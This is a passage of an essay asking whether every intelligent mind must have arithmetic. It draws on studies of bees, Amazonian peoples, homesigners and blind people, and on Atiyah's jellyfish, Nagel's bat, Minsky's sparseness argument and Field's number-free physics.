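A later study answers part of the objection. Giurfa, Marcout and colleagues (2022), in *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line*, trained honeybees to find sugar at a central display that always had three shapes. They then gave the bees two identical displays, one on the left and one on the right. When both had one shape, 26 of 28 first choices went to the left. When both had five, 22 of 28 went to the right. Bees trained with one shape tended to look for three on the right, while bees trained with five looked for three on the left. The result held when the person running the tests did not know how each bee had been trained.

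Giurfa and colleagues also tested whether the bees were using edge length. They trained bees with three shapes that had a total edge length of 24 cm, then showed them two single rectangles, one with 24 cm of edge and one with 12 cm. A bee looking for the familiar edge length should have gone to the larger rectangle, whichever side it was on. Instead, 22 of 30 first choices were to the left, where a bee that had learned three should expect to find one. In a last experiment, they matched the displays for perimeter, area and density, and found the same pattern. They do not list spatial frequency, which the nine-neuron model relies on, among the matched cues, although matching the perimeter probably reduces differences in spatial frequency too.

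The number-line results make it more likely that bees respond to number in some form, at least up to five. They might also reflect a general sense of amount, since other experiments suggest that bees link larger numbers with larger sizes. Even if Howard and colleagues are right, a bee that can add one to a handful of shapes does not have arithmetic in Pantsar's sense, because it has no rule that would let it work out 57 + 1.

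### People with few number words

The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people of the Brazilian Amazon, are a better test of whether intelligence requires exact number than bees or robins, because people disagree about how intelligent those animals are but can't reasonably doubt that the Pirahã are intelligent. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon reported that the Pirahã language had only three quantity words, meaning "roughly one", "roughly two" and "many". He asked Pirahã adults to match sets of objects and concluded from the results that they did not represent exact quantities above three.

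Michael Frank and colleagues tested the Pirahã again and concluded in 2008 that none of the three words had an exact meaning, not even the word for "one". "They don't count and they have no number words," Edward Gibson, who led the work, told *Discover*. But the Pirahã could match larger sets, such as a row of spools of thread, when they could put one object beside each spool. They had trouble when they couldn't do this, for instance because the first set was hidden.

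The Mundurukú, another people of the Brazilian Amazon, have expressions for numbers up to about five. According to *The counting principle makes number words unique*, they use only "one" and "two" precisely. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues recount that when Pierre Pica and colleagues tested them in 2004, the Mundurukú could compare large sets approximately and, as is usual, did better when the ratio between the sets was larger. On tasks that needed an exact answer, they did worse as the sets grew.

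These results don't establish that number words explain the difference. The Pirahã and the Mundurukú also have less schooling and trade than most people who can count, and they need exact numbers less often. To separate the effect of language from that of the rest of culture, researchers needed to study people who had no number words but lived among people who could count.

Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, in *Number without a language model* (2011), found four such people in Nicaragua. They were homesigners, deaf adults who could not hear the Spanish around them, had never learned a sign language, and communicated with their own gestures. They had paid jobs and hearing friends. They did as well as their hearing friends and siblings on tests of mental rotation, which involve imagining an object being turned. They recognised coins and notes, and most could judge whether nine 10-unit coins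 were worth more or less than a 100-unit note.

When money wasn't involved, the homesigners' use of number became approximate above three. One of them, retelling a story about ten sheep, held up nine fingers. When the researchers showed them cards with pictures of objects and gave them as long as they liked, they held up the right number of fingers every time for one, two and three, but only 44 per cent of the time for larger sets. On matching tasks with more than three items, they were right 33 per cent of the time. Four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school scored 91 per cent, and two deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94 per cent, so neither deafness nor a lack of schooling can explain the gap. When everyone saw the cards for only a second or two and had to estimate, the hearing Nicaraguans dropped to 34 per cent, about the same as the homesigners' 31 per cent.

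The homesigners did understand that a set has a definite size. In another task, an experimenter put objects in a box, held up fingers to show how many there were, and then stirred the objects, removed one or doubled their number. If the number had not changed, the homesigners almost always repeated the original gesture. If it had changed, they never repeated it, and they usually adjusted their fingers in the right direction. But they lacked a dependable way to find the new number. They sometimes raised one finger for each object they could see. A tally like this would have helped most when the experimenter knocked on their fists and asked for the same number of knocks back, but none of them used one then.

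Four people is a small sample, and results among deaf Nicaraguans vary. In *Numerosity and number signs in deaf Nicaraguan adults*, Flaherty and Senghas (2011) gave 11 matching and counting tasks to 30 deaf and 10 hearing adults. They too concluded that living in a numerate culture is not enough to make a person numerate. But according to a Columbia University summary of the project, some adults who could not recite a list of number words could still judge large sets exactly in certain situations. Memorising such a list may therefore be the usual way to acquire exact number, but not the only way.

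The most informative study, *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi, 2022), compared people within a single culture, the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. Tsimane' number words follow a regular pattern, with "ten-one" for eleven, and can go well past 40, but not every adult has learned to count that far. The study tested 30 adults. According to MIT News, 15 could count to somewhere between 6 and 20, and the other 15 to at least 40.

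The researchers laid objects in a row from side to side, and each participant had to lay out the same number in a line leading away from them. The change of direction made it hard to pair the objects one by one. People matched the rows exactly up to just below the highest number they could count to, and after that they estimated. Someone who could count only to 10 began to make mistakes just short of 10, while a neighbour who could count to 40 still matched the rows exactly at that point.

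People who count higher may also have had more schooling or more practice with trade, which could make them better at matching in general. But general skill would not explain why each person's accuracy gave out near the end of their own list of number words. This is strong evidence that the accuracy comes from the list itself. *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation* (Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2012) also supports this, reporting that people who can count have more trouble with exact number while another task occupies their capacity for words.

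Pitt and colleagues conclude that language enables large exact numbers. But every adult in their study had a full language, and the adults differed in how many number words they had learned. Symbols other than words might also enable such numbers. Emma Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, gives the example of an abacus, whose counters can represent enormous numbers without words. Number can also become less dependent on language later in life, since some people who lose much of their language to brain damage can still do sums.

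Learning a first language late may affect how children represent even the smallest numbers. In *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities*, Quam, Carrigan and colleagues (2025) tested 153 children aged three to seven using a wooden elephant. An experimenter dropped two or three balls into its head, and the child had to say whether they had all come out of the trunk. The odds of getting both trials right were about 2.6 times as high for children who had a spoken or signed language from birth as for deaf and hard-of-hearing children who got access to a language later. Each child had only two trials, so the measure is crude. The result is surprising because infants and many animals can keep track of sets this small without language. A long delay in learning a language may disturb a child's development more generally, in which case the result would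 not show that tracking three balls requires words.

### Evidence against the need for number words

In *Numerical thought with and without words* (2008), the psychologist Brian Butterworth and colleagues compared young children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, two Australian languages that have very few number words, with English-speaking Indigenous children in Melbourne. The groups performed about equally well on tasks such as reproducing a set of counters from memory. Contrary to Pitt, Butterworth and colleagues concluded that the children had the same concepts of number whether or not they had words for them.

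However, equal scores are hard to interpret at this age. Children who are only beginning to count may estimate even when they know some number words, and groups that all estimate would score equally well even if none of the children could represent exact numbers. The study is good evidence that children who speak these languages are not behind in their grasp of quantity, but weaker evidence that they can tell 14 from 15, and the Tsimane' results concern sets of roughly that size.

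Researchers can also be wrong about which languages lack number words. Awetý, the language of about 365 people in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, was earlier described as having five or ten unstable number terms. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues, one of whom is a linguist and native speaker, found exactly twenty. The terms describe counting on the body. The word for three refers to a pair "without a side", the word for six refers to crossing over to the other hand, and the words for ten and twenty mean that our hands and our feet, respectively, are complete.

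Twelve Awetý speakers did 13 tasks, including counting, subtraction and matching wooden blocks to other blocks or to a series of recorded knocks. They reproduced rows and scattered groups of up to 20 blocks correctly about 95 per cent of the time, but were correct only 88 per cent of the time with knocks in random order. A comparison group of 12 Portuguese speakers did slightly better on these tasks, but the samples were too small to show whether the difference was real. Every Awetý speaker who took the counting task reached twenty, and the speakers said it was impossible to count further in Awetý.

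This corrects the claim that Amazonian peoples in general cannot count, but it doesn't contradict Pitt and colleagues, who would expect people with twenty number words to handle exact numbers up to twenty. A test with 25 blocks would be informative, but nobody has given them one yet. The results would still be hard to interpret, because many Awetý people know other languages, and the younger ones increasingly speak Portuguese, which has words for numbers of any size.

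### Culture and ability

The Pirahã, the Mundurukú and those Tsimane' who count only to 10 have ordinary human intelligence. Their lack of a number system, or their use of only part of one, reflects their culture and what they have had the chance to learn, not their ability. This is particularly clear among the Tsimane', because some people count only to 10 while others in the same community count past 40. Schooling strongly affects when Tsimane' children learn to count, but more than half of adults who never went to school can count fully, perhaps because they buy and sell things.

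A number system is reaching the Pano languages of western Amazonia from outside. For *Making up numbers in Pano languages* (2025), Zariquiey, Núñez and colleagues interviewed 15 speakers of seven of these languages. All seven have a word for a single thing and a word for a pair, but neither word belongs to a counting list, just as English speakers don't count "single, pair, three". When the researchers asked about larger quantities, speakers improvised. Most used "hand" for five, while speakers of Marinawa said "pair and pair and single", and people often disagreed about higher numbers. The researchers also recorded speakers explaining how to make medicines, food and tools. They expected these explanations to include numbers but heard very few.

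Shipibo-Konibo belongs to the same language family but has a full decimal system. Its speakers borrowed most of it from Quechua, a language of the Andes, possibly in the early eighteenth century. This did not require a different kind of brain. Because of trade and contact with outsiders, many speakers of the other Pano languages now borrow Spanish numbers.

Some intelligent beings live without arithmetic, and a great many probably have, since Pantsar describes its invention as quite rare in human history. A rough sense of quantity comes much more easily to people and many animals, and it is enough for a good deal of hunting, cooking and toolmaking. But people without arithmetic could learn it, as the Shipibo-Konibo did, just as an unschooled adult could learn to read. We therefore cannot tell from their example whether an intelligent mind could be unable to learn arithmetic.

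## Senses, objects and the jellyfish that has nothing to count

People without arithmetic still live among things they could learn to count, such as fish, children and canoes. The mathematician Michael Atiyah imagined an intelligent creature that never encounters anything countable. His example appears in *Creation v Discovery* (Times Higher Education, 1995), a review of a book that records a debate between the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux and the mathematician Alain Connes. Connes believes that numbers and circles exist independently of any mind. If he is right, Atiyah remarks, mathematics should be the best way to communicate with extraterrestrials.

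Atiyah found this view attractive, especially for whole numbers, because counting seems so basic. But he imagined that intelligence had arisen in a vast, solitary jellyfish deep in the Pacific instead of in humans. The jellyfish would sense the motion, temperature and pressure of the water but never encounter a separate object. Its experience would be continuous, so "there would be nothing to count".

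In *Did we invent number theory?*, from an interview recorded in 1997, Atiyah retold the story with gigantic bits of protoplasm floating in a sea. He thought that they would lack counting but have ideas of volume, pressure and measurement, and that geometry or mechanics would come naturally to them. The writer Karl Sabbagh had a similar idea in *What Is Your Question?* (2002), where he pictured beings made of density differences in a gas, with no boundaries between one being and the next. He noted that if such beings exist, a message built on prime numbers would be a poor way to reach them.

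Atiyah's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- A mind gets its concepts from experience.
- The jellyfish's experience is continuous and contains no separate items.
- Forming the concept of number requires separate items to count.
- Therefore the jellyfish, however intelligent, would not form the concept of number.

Atiyah supports the claim about experience with the example of "two", which he says stands for what all the pairs we have met have in common, much as "chair" stands for what chairs have in common. He thinks people create the concepts and then discover how they are connected, so mathematics is not simply made up. For example, anyone who lays out 15 pebbles in three rows of five can walk round the table and see five rows of three.

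### Whether numbers exist and whether anyone has thought of them

In The Big Questions' *Jellyfish Math*, the economist Steven Landsburg thinks the example proves the opposite of what Atiyah intended. The Earth would still have one moon even if the jellyfish never heard of it. Likewise, 1,729 would still equal both 1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³, and no smaller number could be split into two positive whole-number cubes in more than one way. Landsburg concludes that 1 + 1 = 2 is a truth and not an invention, because it holds whether or not any creature is aware of it.

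*Atiyah's Jellyfish*, an undated essay from the University of Otago in New Zealand, defends the same view with an example from local history. In 1770, James Cook's expedition mistook Banks Peninsula for an island and named it Banks Island, and nobody realised the mistake until 1809. Explorers can miss or misdescribe a coastline without having invented it, and mathematicians could do the same with mathematics.

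Landsburg is right that a creature's ignorance of numbers does not show that numbers depend on minds. But it doesn't show that they are independent of minds either, because if people construct numbers, a jellyfish that had constructed none would also be ignorant of them.

Landsburg and Atiyah agree about which minds have the *concept* of number. Landsburg accepts that an intelligent creature might not know that one plus one makes two, so his objection doesn't support the view that every intelligent mind has arithmetic.

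### Pulses and warm spells

A more damaging objection is that the jellyfish does have something to count. The Otago essay points out that real jellyfish swim by pulsing, and that a thinking one could discover counting from its own pulses. Atiyah can't easily rule this out, because pulsing changes motion and pressure, which are among the few things he lets the jellyfish sense.

In *The dialectic between nature and culture*, the mathematician Giuseppe Longo traces number to two older practices: picking out separate objects in space and perceiving a rhythm in time. He credits the idea of counting in time to the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. The concept of number captures what the two practices have in common, so a creature with no separate objects to pick out would lack only the first of these sources.

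Atiyah's protoplasm drifts, so perhaps it has no pulse. Even then, a smoothly changing experience can contain episodes. Suppose that the water starts at 4.0 degrees, warms to 4.6, cools to 4.1, warms again to 4.5 and returns to 4.0, without ever jumping. If "warm" means above 4.3 degrees, there have been two warm spells. A threshold of 4.05 gives one long spell, and 4.55 gives one short one. The number of spells therefore depends on the creature's threshold. The creature's needs might set that threshold, though the water does not. For example, if the creature can feed only above 4.3 degrees, the two warm spells are two separate meals.

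Mathematics offers a parallel in a formal language for describing a continuous line, in which one can add, multiply and compare quantities. One can define 1, 2 or any other particular whole number in it, but it follows from work by the logician Alfred Tarski that no formula in the language picks out all the whole numbers and nothing else. So a rich mathematics of smooth quantities can do without a general idea of whole number, as Atiyah supposed. But adding a repeating wave, the sine function, is enough to introduce that idea, because the wave crosses zero at evenly spaced points, which a formula can use to pick out the whole numbers.

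A mind may have something to count and still not count. Desert ants keep track of their steps, probably without any concept of number. The Pirahã have heartbeats and live among separate objects, but they do not count. The pulses and warm spells show only that the jellyfish could perhaps form the concept of number.

### Building numbers from the empty set

Perhaps the jellyfish doesn't need to find anything in the water, because it could build numbers by thought alone. A reader of a blog called Normblog made this case on behalf of an imaginary friend, a jellyfish named Jelly von Neumann. The name refers to the mathematician John von Neumann, who devised the standard way of building numbers out of sets. A set is a collection considered as a single thing, and curly brackets enclose its members. The construction starts with the empty set, which has no members:

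- 0 is the empty set, { }.
- 1 is {0}, the set whose only member is 0. Written out in full, it is {{ }}.
- 2 is {0, 1}, the set whose members are 0 and 1. In full, it is {{ }, {{ }}}.

Each number is the set of all the numbers before it, so 3 is {0, 1, 2}, and the rule can be repeated without end. Building numbers this way does not require having seen fish or any other objects to count.

Vukutu's *The mathematics of jellyfish leaves much to be desired* quotes this construction and criticises nearly every line of it. Some of the complaints are weak. One is that a creature could not recognise an empty set unless it could already count to zero, but noticing that a bowl is empty doesn't require counting. Another is that calling the empty set "0" presupposes the number, but any other label would work as well.

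A better objection is that the construction assumes a mind that can already tell a set from its members and one set from another. To reach 2, the jellyfish must recognise that the empty set differs from the set containing it, and keep both in mind. This requires separate items, though not yet counting, so a mind in which every thought blended into the next could not do it.

It is doubtful that an intelligent mind could have nothing to count. If the jellyfish has a concept of warm water and another of cold water that it can reuse tomorrow, it has two concepts, and it might notice that there are two. A reader of The Big Questions suggested more simply that the jellyfish could start from itself as one thing. Atiyah could answer that the jellyfish represents warmth only as a continuous scale and has no idea where its body ends, but that would make its intelligence harder to believe in.

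Von Neumann's construction shows that numbers can be built from sets, but it is poor evidence about how a mind would arrive at them. He published it in the 1920s, thousands of years after people began counting, and he knew what he was trying to build. If Minsky is right that almost any search through simple processes will come across counting, the jellyfish would have an easier route to numbers.

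### Could such a creature be intelligent?

Atiyah stipulates that the jellyfish is intelligent. But if the sea were perfectly uniform, no choice, including which way to swim, would leave the animal better or worse off, and a brain would waste food. Minsky notes that every computer in an animal's head burdens it "in clumsiness and nourishment", and Longo observes that animal brains first formed to manage movement through space. Natural selection there would presumably favour a jellyfish that did no thinking.

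Evolution also needs a population, so a jellyfish that evolved must have had ancestors and probably rivals. These are separate things, and it would sometimes be useful for the jellyfish to tell them apart. The jellyfish could be the last of its kind, or somebody could have built it, but each of these assumptions makes it less like anything a biologist would expect to find.

However, a continuous sea can still have currents, layers and eddies, as real oceans do, and predicting them is hard enough to occupy a very capable mind. A creature that fed on dissolved nutrients might benefit from predicting where the water would carry them next week, even if it never met a solid object. This seems the best way to defend the example, since it gives the jellyfish a use for its intelligence.

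An eddy has no sharp edge, but it can hold together for months as it drifts, taking its warm or cold water with it. The creature could predict an eddy's path more easily by treating it as one object. Weather forecasters treat hurricanes the same way, naming them and counting them every season, although a hurricane is only moving air and water.

A jellyfish in a sea with nothing worth counting would probably have little reason to think, and a sea where it had more reason to think would contain things worth treating as separate. None of this shows that an intelligent jellyfish with no concept of number is logically impossible.

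### Minsky's argument for objects

Minsky imagines a critic who asks why aliens couldn't perceive scenes as wholes, as a "steady flow of formless space in time", instead of breaking them into things. This is close to how Atiyah's jellyfish experiences the water. Minsky replies that such a mind could hardly learn, because 50 features allow about a quadrillion different scenes and few would ever recur.

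Grouping features into objects greatly reduces how much a mind has to learn. If the 50 features belong to ten objects with five features each, each object has 2^5, or 32, possible states, so a mind that learns what to expect from each object in each state has 320 cases to learn. If the objects also affect one another in pairs, it must learn about 45 pairs with 1,024 joint states each, which adds 46,080 cases. The total is still only about one case for every 24 billion whole scenes.

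Objects also let a mind reuse the same machinery. It can turn its whole attention to one part of a problem, then to the next, without needing a separate piece of brain for each combination. Minsky contrasts this with a hologram, which stores an image as a pattern spread over the entire plate. Holograms make it easy to check whether one picture contains a copy of another, but hard to check whether it contains two smaller pictures in a certain relation, such as one above the other, because the features are hard to access separately.

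The argument is weaker for a creature with the jellyfish's senses. Minsky's features are either present or absent, whereas temperature and pressure vary smoothly. If the water differs only slightly from yesterday's, yesterday's response will usually work almost as well. A mind could learn much from such near matches without dividing anything up, as swimmers learn how hard to kick. But Atiyah's jellyfish is vast and would presumably feel the water at many points on its body. Three senses at 17 points give 51 quantities, and near matches on all of them at once would be rare.

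A mind might also divide a scene into parts that are not objects. Physicists often describe the surface of the sea as a sum of many waves, each extending across all of it. A creature that tracked the strength of a few dozen waves would save almost as much memory as one that tracked objects, if the waves behaved predictably. Minsky holds that thinking in terms of objects evolves easily and that there seem to be no easily evolved alternatives. He makes a strong case that minds need reusable parts, but a weaker one that those parts must be things with boundaries. He calls his own arguments "very weak", so he might have accepted waves as a possible exception.

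### What people born blind know about colour

The premise that concepts come from experience still needs to be tested. The philosopher John Locke held a strict version of it. He thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour, and that one who was told marigolds are yellow might think yellow is a texture. Colour is a good test because nothing people can touch or hear is much like it.

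The evidence from blind people is against Locke. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, describe Kelli, a blind four-year-old who understood that colours belong to physical objects and that only eyes can detect them. *Consensus Paper*, a review of work on abstract concepts, adds that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green.

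Judy Kim and colleagues designed a study to find out whether blind people had memorised such facts without understanding them. According to Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, they tested 20 adults who were blind from birth and 19 sighted adults. When asked for a common colour of a banana, only half the blind participants said yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries, or two stop signs, to be the same colour, and were less confident about two books.

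The researchers then asked everyone to imagine a remote island with unfamiliar objects, such as green gems that the islanders used for power, and to judge how likely the next gem was to be green too. The objects were invented, so nobody could have memorised the answers. Blind and sighted participants again reasoned similarly. They expected natural things of the same kind to share a colour, but expected this of manufactured things only when the colour served a purpose. When they explained why objects such as stop signs have their colours, about half of each group appealed to convention and about a quarter to visibility.

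Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, looked more closely at how blind people work out what things look like. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. A separate group rated how much having many colours would help each object's function.

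These ratings predicted both groups' estimates about equally well, with a correlation of 0.82 for the blind participants and 0.84 for the sighted ones. But the groups justified their answers differently. A sighted participant said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant reasoned that colours catch a child's attention. Seeing things still helped, as blind individuals' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted comparison group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people's estimates.

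Kim, Elli and Bedny's study of what people know about animals' appearance shows where inference fails. They asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. This is surprising if blind people learn mainly by remembering descriptions, because sighted people found colour by far the easiest of the three to describe.

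Kim and colleagues think that blind people infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, while most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. This method works well for feathers but badly for colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. It can also work better than looking. Sharks have scales too fine to see easily, and 55 per cent of the blind participants said sharks have scales, compared with 20 per cent of the sighted.

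People can also know about colour without relying on it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most of the blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who became blind early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

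So a concept does not have to come through the sense that seems to be its natural source, but this is little help to the jellyfish. The blind participants learned about colour from people who could see, and they reasoned from what they already knew about animals, books and children. The jellyfish has never met an object. It also has nobody to learn from, though Atiyah may have made it solitary only to stop it from counting other jellyfish.

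### The bat

Blind people can know a great deal about red without knowing what it is like to see it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* made this kind of gap famous. Many bats find their way by making high-pitched calls and listening to the echoes. A person can study how this works, or imagine hanging upside down and catching insects by mouth. Nagel argued that such imagining reveals only what it would be like for a *person* to behave like a bat, and that what it is like for the bat remains out of reach.

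Sharing an experience is different from sharing a concept. A bat using echoes and a bird-watcher using sight may both distinguish moths from leaves, and expect moths to fly off and leaves to stay put. To that extent, they group the same things and use the grouping in the same way.

Nagel thought that some concepts depend on having the right experience. He imagined a Martian scientist without vision who could understand a rainbow as a physical phenomenon but never grasp the human concept of one. The research on blindness suggests that only part of such a concept depends on sight. Someone who has never seen red may be unable to know what it looks like, but they can still learn that it resembles orange and is useful on a stop sign.

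A person can also have an experience without connecting it to a concept they already have. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a blind person who knew cubes and spheres by touch would recognise them on first gaining sight. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes five children, aged 8 to 17, who had little or no eyesight until treatment. Afterwards they could tell objects apart by sight, but could not match them to the objects they already knew by touch.

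Number depends less than colour does on any one kind of experience, since a person who can count recognises three taps on the shoulder as readily as three flashes of light. We may be unable to know what it is like for a bat to perceive three moths, as Nagel argued, but that alone would not prevent the bat from having the concept of three. Likewise, whether a jellyfish could have a concept of number depends on whether it can pick out separate items among its sensations, however foreign those sensations are to us.

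## Whether every technological intelligence must discover arithmetic

A creature that can tell one thing from another could form the concept of number, but it might never do so. Many scientists who think about contact with aliens expect any species with radio to have formed it. Whyte recounts that at a 1971 conference, the historian William McNeill doubted that people could make sense of an alien signal. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, replied that McNeill had forgotten about mathematics, "a natural language" that humans and aliens would share. McNeill did not change his mind, but most of the conference sided with Crick.

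Crick said that one could easily argue that every technological intelligence must discover arithmetic. Minsky did so in 1985, and his argument is probably the best one for this view.

### Minsky's search through simple machines

Minsky starts from what he calls the sparseness principle, which is that if two fairly simple processes produce similar things, those things will usually be identical. The number of short sets of rules is limited, so a mind that searches among them will keep finding the same few ideas and no slight variants of them. He compares such ideas to islands. Arithmetic is the only one he works through, though he suspects that some ideas about objects, causes and goals are islands too.

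The principle came partly from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They wrote down Turing machines one after another, starting with the simplest, to see what each would do. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an imaginary computer with a long tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a small number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Given enough tape and time, some Turing machine can calculate anything that an ordinary computer can.

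Of the first few thousand machines, some stopped, many erased their data, and most soon began repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all lengthened a string of symbols, one symbol at a time, without end. Minsky calls these A-machines.

An A-machine can be tiny. This one has a single state and two rules:

- If the square has a mark on it, leave the mark and move right.
- If the square is blank, write a mark and move right.

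If an A-machine starts at the left end of a row of three marks, it runs to the end of the row and lengthens it to four marks, then five, then six. Minsky calls anything that counts in a similar but not identical way a B-machine. He thinks the simplest B-machine must be so much more complicated than an A-machine that a brain would find many A-machines first.

He also tries to alter arithmetic slightly and finds that he can't. Suppose the number 4 does not exist, so people count 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7. They still need an answer to 2 + 2. If the answer is 5, then 5 is even, and 7 and 9 must be even as well. Counting to 5 now takes four steps, so to work out 5 + 5 they count four steps on from 5 and reach 9. This is just 4 + 4 = 8 with 4 renamed 5 and 8 renamed 9, so the numbers' properties haven't changed.

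Making two different numbers equal breaks more of arithmetic. If 139 and 145 are the same, then their difference, 6, must be zero. Since 9 is 6 + 3, 4 + 5 must equal 3, and a farmer who puts four sheep in a field and then adds five more has three. Minsky concludes that anything resembling arithmetic either is arithmetic or is hopelessly complicated, and that this is why people communicate so perfectly about numbers.

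Some historical evidence supports Minsky's view. The Babylonians counted in sixties and the Maya in twenties, and although neither people could have learned from the other, their sums agree. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, the particle physicist Daniel Whiteson recalls asking the linguist Noam Chomsky about aliens and hearing that they probably do arithmetic. Whiteson thinks Chomsky's opinion came from Minsky's work.

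### From a list of machines to an evolving mind

Minsky went through his machines in order, simplest first, and he says that evolution must also try relatively simple systems before complicated ones. This is only roughly true. Evolution alters animals that already work, so it produces a slightly different fish rather than the next-simplest design for a mind. Whether it can easily produce a counting process therefore depends on the animal it starts from.

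A few thousand machines is also a very small sample. By one common way of counting, there are 64 Turing machines with one state and two symbols, 20,736 with two states, and nearly 17 million with three, so Minsky and Bobrow may not have got past two states. Minsky could reply that the beginning of the search is what matters, because every mind will find whatever turns up there. Simulations support him to some extent, since networks of very few artificial neurons can do tasks that resemble counting.

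The bigger problem is that a Turing machine already works in separate units, with a tape divided into squares and a head that moves in steps. A device that can only write whole marks on separate squares has few ways to build anything except by adding marks. If Minsky had searched through the simplest processes for smoothly varying quantities, such as the concentrations of chemicals in a cell, the first interesting behaviour might well have been growth, decay or oscillation. Atiyah's jellyfish would presumably find those first. Minsky's result depends on his choice of machine, as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends on the choice of reference computer.

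Minsky is also too quick to dismiss the arithmetic in which 6 equals zero. It has only six numbers, so it is simpler than ordinary arithmetic, and we use something very like it every day when we work out that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Minsky calls such systems useless for keeping track of real things, which is true for sheep but not for hours, weekdays and tides. The machines he saw going round in circles were arguably doing arithmetic of this kind. A species that cared about tides and had no possessions to count might use it for a long time, but it would need ordinary numbers to count how many tides had passed.

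A counting process is not the same as a concept of number. An A-machine's rows of marks look just like Pantsar's simplest arithmetical system, N, NN, NNN. A shepherd who uses Pantsar's marks can make one for each sheep, compare tonight's row with last night's, and see that a sheep is missing. The A-machine can't do any of this because it only adds marks, and nothing in it uses the length of the row.

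Minsky thinks some A-machines will inevitably appear somewhere in a growing mind. If so, the Pirahã have them too, yet Pirahã adults do not count. Getting from the process to the concept must take something more, such as number words, trade or a teacher. A species that builds radio telescopes has probably had plenty of trade and teachers. So Minsky's argument makes arithmetic likely, but not inevitable, for a species that keeps searching and has a use for what it finds. Minsky himself allows that the argument may apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when a species still cares about survival and control of the physical world.

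### Bees as a model for aliens

Bee researchers Scarlett Howard and Adrian Dyer and physicist Andrew Greentree have recently used evidence from bees to argue for a similar conclusion. Their paper appeared in the art and science journal *Leonardo*, and they summarise it in the Monash Lens article *Can we use bees as a model of intelligent alien life*. They point out that bees and humans are only distantly related. Besides the zero and addition experiments, they cite others in which honeybees seemed to sort quantities into odd and even and to link symbols with numbers. They suggest that mathematics might serve as a universal language if two species so alien to each other can both do it. According to The Independent, they also reason that if bees can grasp mathematical ideas, those ideas probably don't depend on human language.

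The argument depends on the bees having used number rather than edges or patterns, and other researchers dispute that they did. Howard and her colleagues say that adding or subtracting one theoretically allows bees to represent all the natural numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on). Even if the bees did use number, they would have to apply the rule repeatedly to their own results, and nobody has seen a bee add one to its own answer.

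Bees are better evidence about aliens than chimpanzees are, although they still share a distant ancestor with us. Andreas Nieder, a neurobiologist who studies number, attributes the number sense in different groups of vertebrates to convergence under common selection pressures. Judging quantity helps any animal that has to choose the bigger patch of flowers or avoid the bigger group of rivals, and aliens with similar problems might well evolve a similar ability. De Cruz (2019), in *Animal cognition, species invariantism and mathematical realism*, rightly calls the similarities between species remarkable. But the ability that keeps evolving is a sense of quantity, whereas only humans have invented arithmetic, and many human societies never did.

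The experiments are also a poor model of conversation by radio. The bees learned because the right choice earned them sugar water, and a radio message can't deliver a reward like that. If the bees really use number, the work supports the modest claim that a tiny brain very unlike ours can respond to how many things there are.

### Physics without numbers

A species could perhaps develop radio without arithmetic if physics can do without numbers. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), the philosopher Hartry Field tried to show that it can. Field believed that numbers do not exist, and he wanted to answer the many philosophers who believed that they must exist because science needs them.

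He built on the geometry of the mathematician David Hilbert, which describes space by relations between points instead of measured distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains two of these relations. A point y is *between* x and z if it lies on the straight line joining them. The segment xy is *congruent* to the segment zw if x is as far from y as z is from w.

Five evenly spaced fence posts, A, B, C, D and E, stand in a straight line. A surveyor might say that the distance from A to E is four times the distance from A to B. Someone without numbers could describe the same fence by saying that B is between A and C, C is between B and D, D is between C and E, and the gaps AB, BC, CD and DE are all congruent.

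Hilbert proved that one can always put the numbers back. For any space that obeys his axioms, there is a function d that gives each pair of points a distance, such that

- xy is congruent to zw exactly when d(x, y) = d(z, w)
- y is between x and z exactly when d(x, y) + d(y, z) = d(x, z)

If posts A, B and C stand in a line, each 2 metres from the next, the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to the distance from A to C, which is 4 metres. Measuring in feet changes all the numbers but not the relations between the distances. Field takes this as a sign that the relations belong to the world and that we use numbers to keep track of them.

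He then extended the method to space-time and to Newton's theory of gravity. Physicists normally give each point a number for its gravitational potential, roughly how much energy a body has because of its position. Field instead makes comparisons such as "the difference in potential between x and y is less than the difference between z and w". Ketland (2023) similarly describes Galilean space-time, the setting of physics before Einstein, using betweenness, congruence and simultaneity. Field also argued that mathematics is *conservative*, meaning that adding it to a number-free theory only shortens the working and gives no conclusions about the physical world that didn't already follow from the theory alone.

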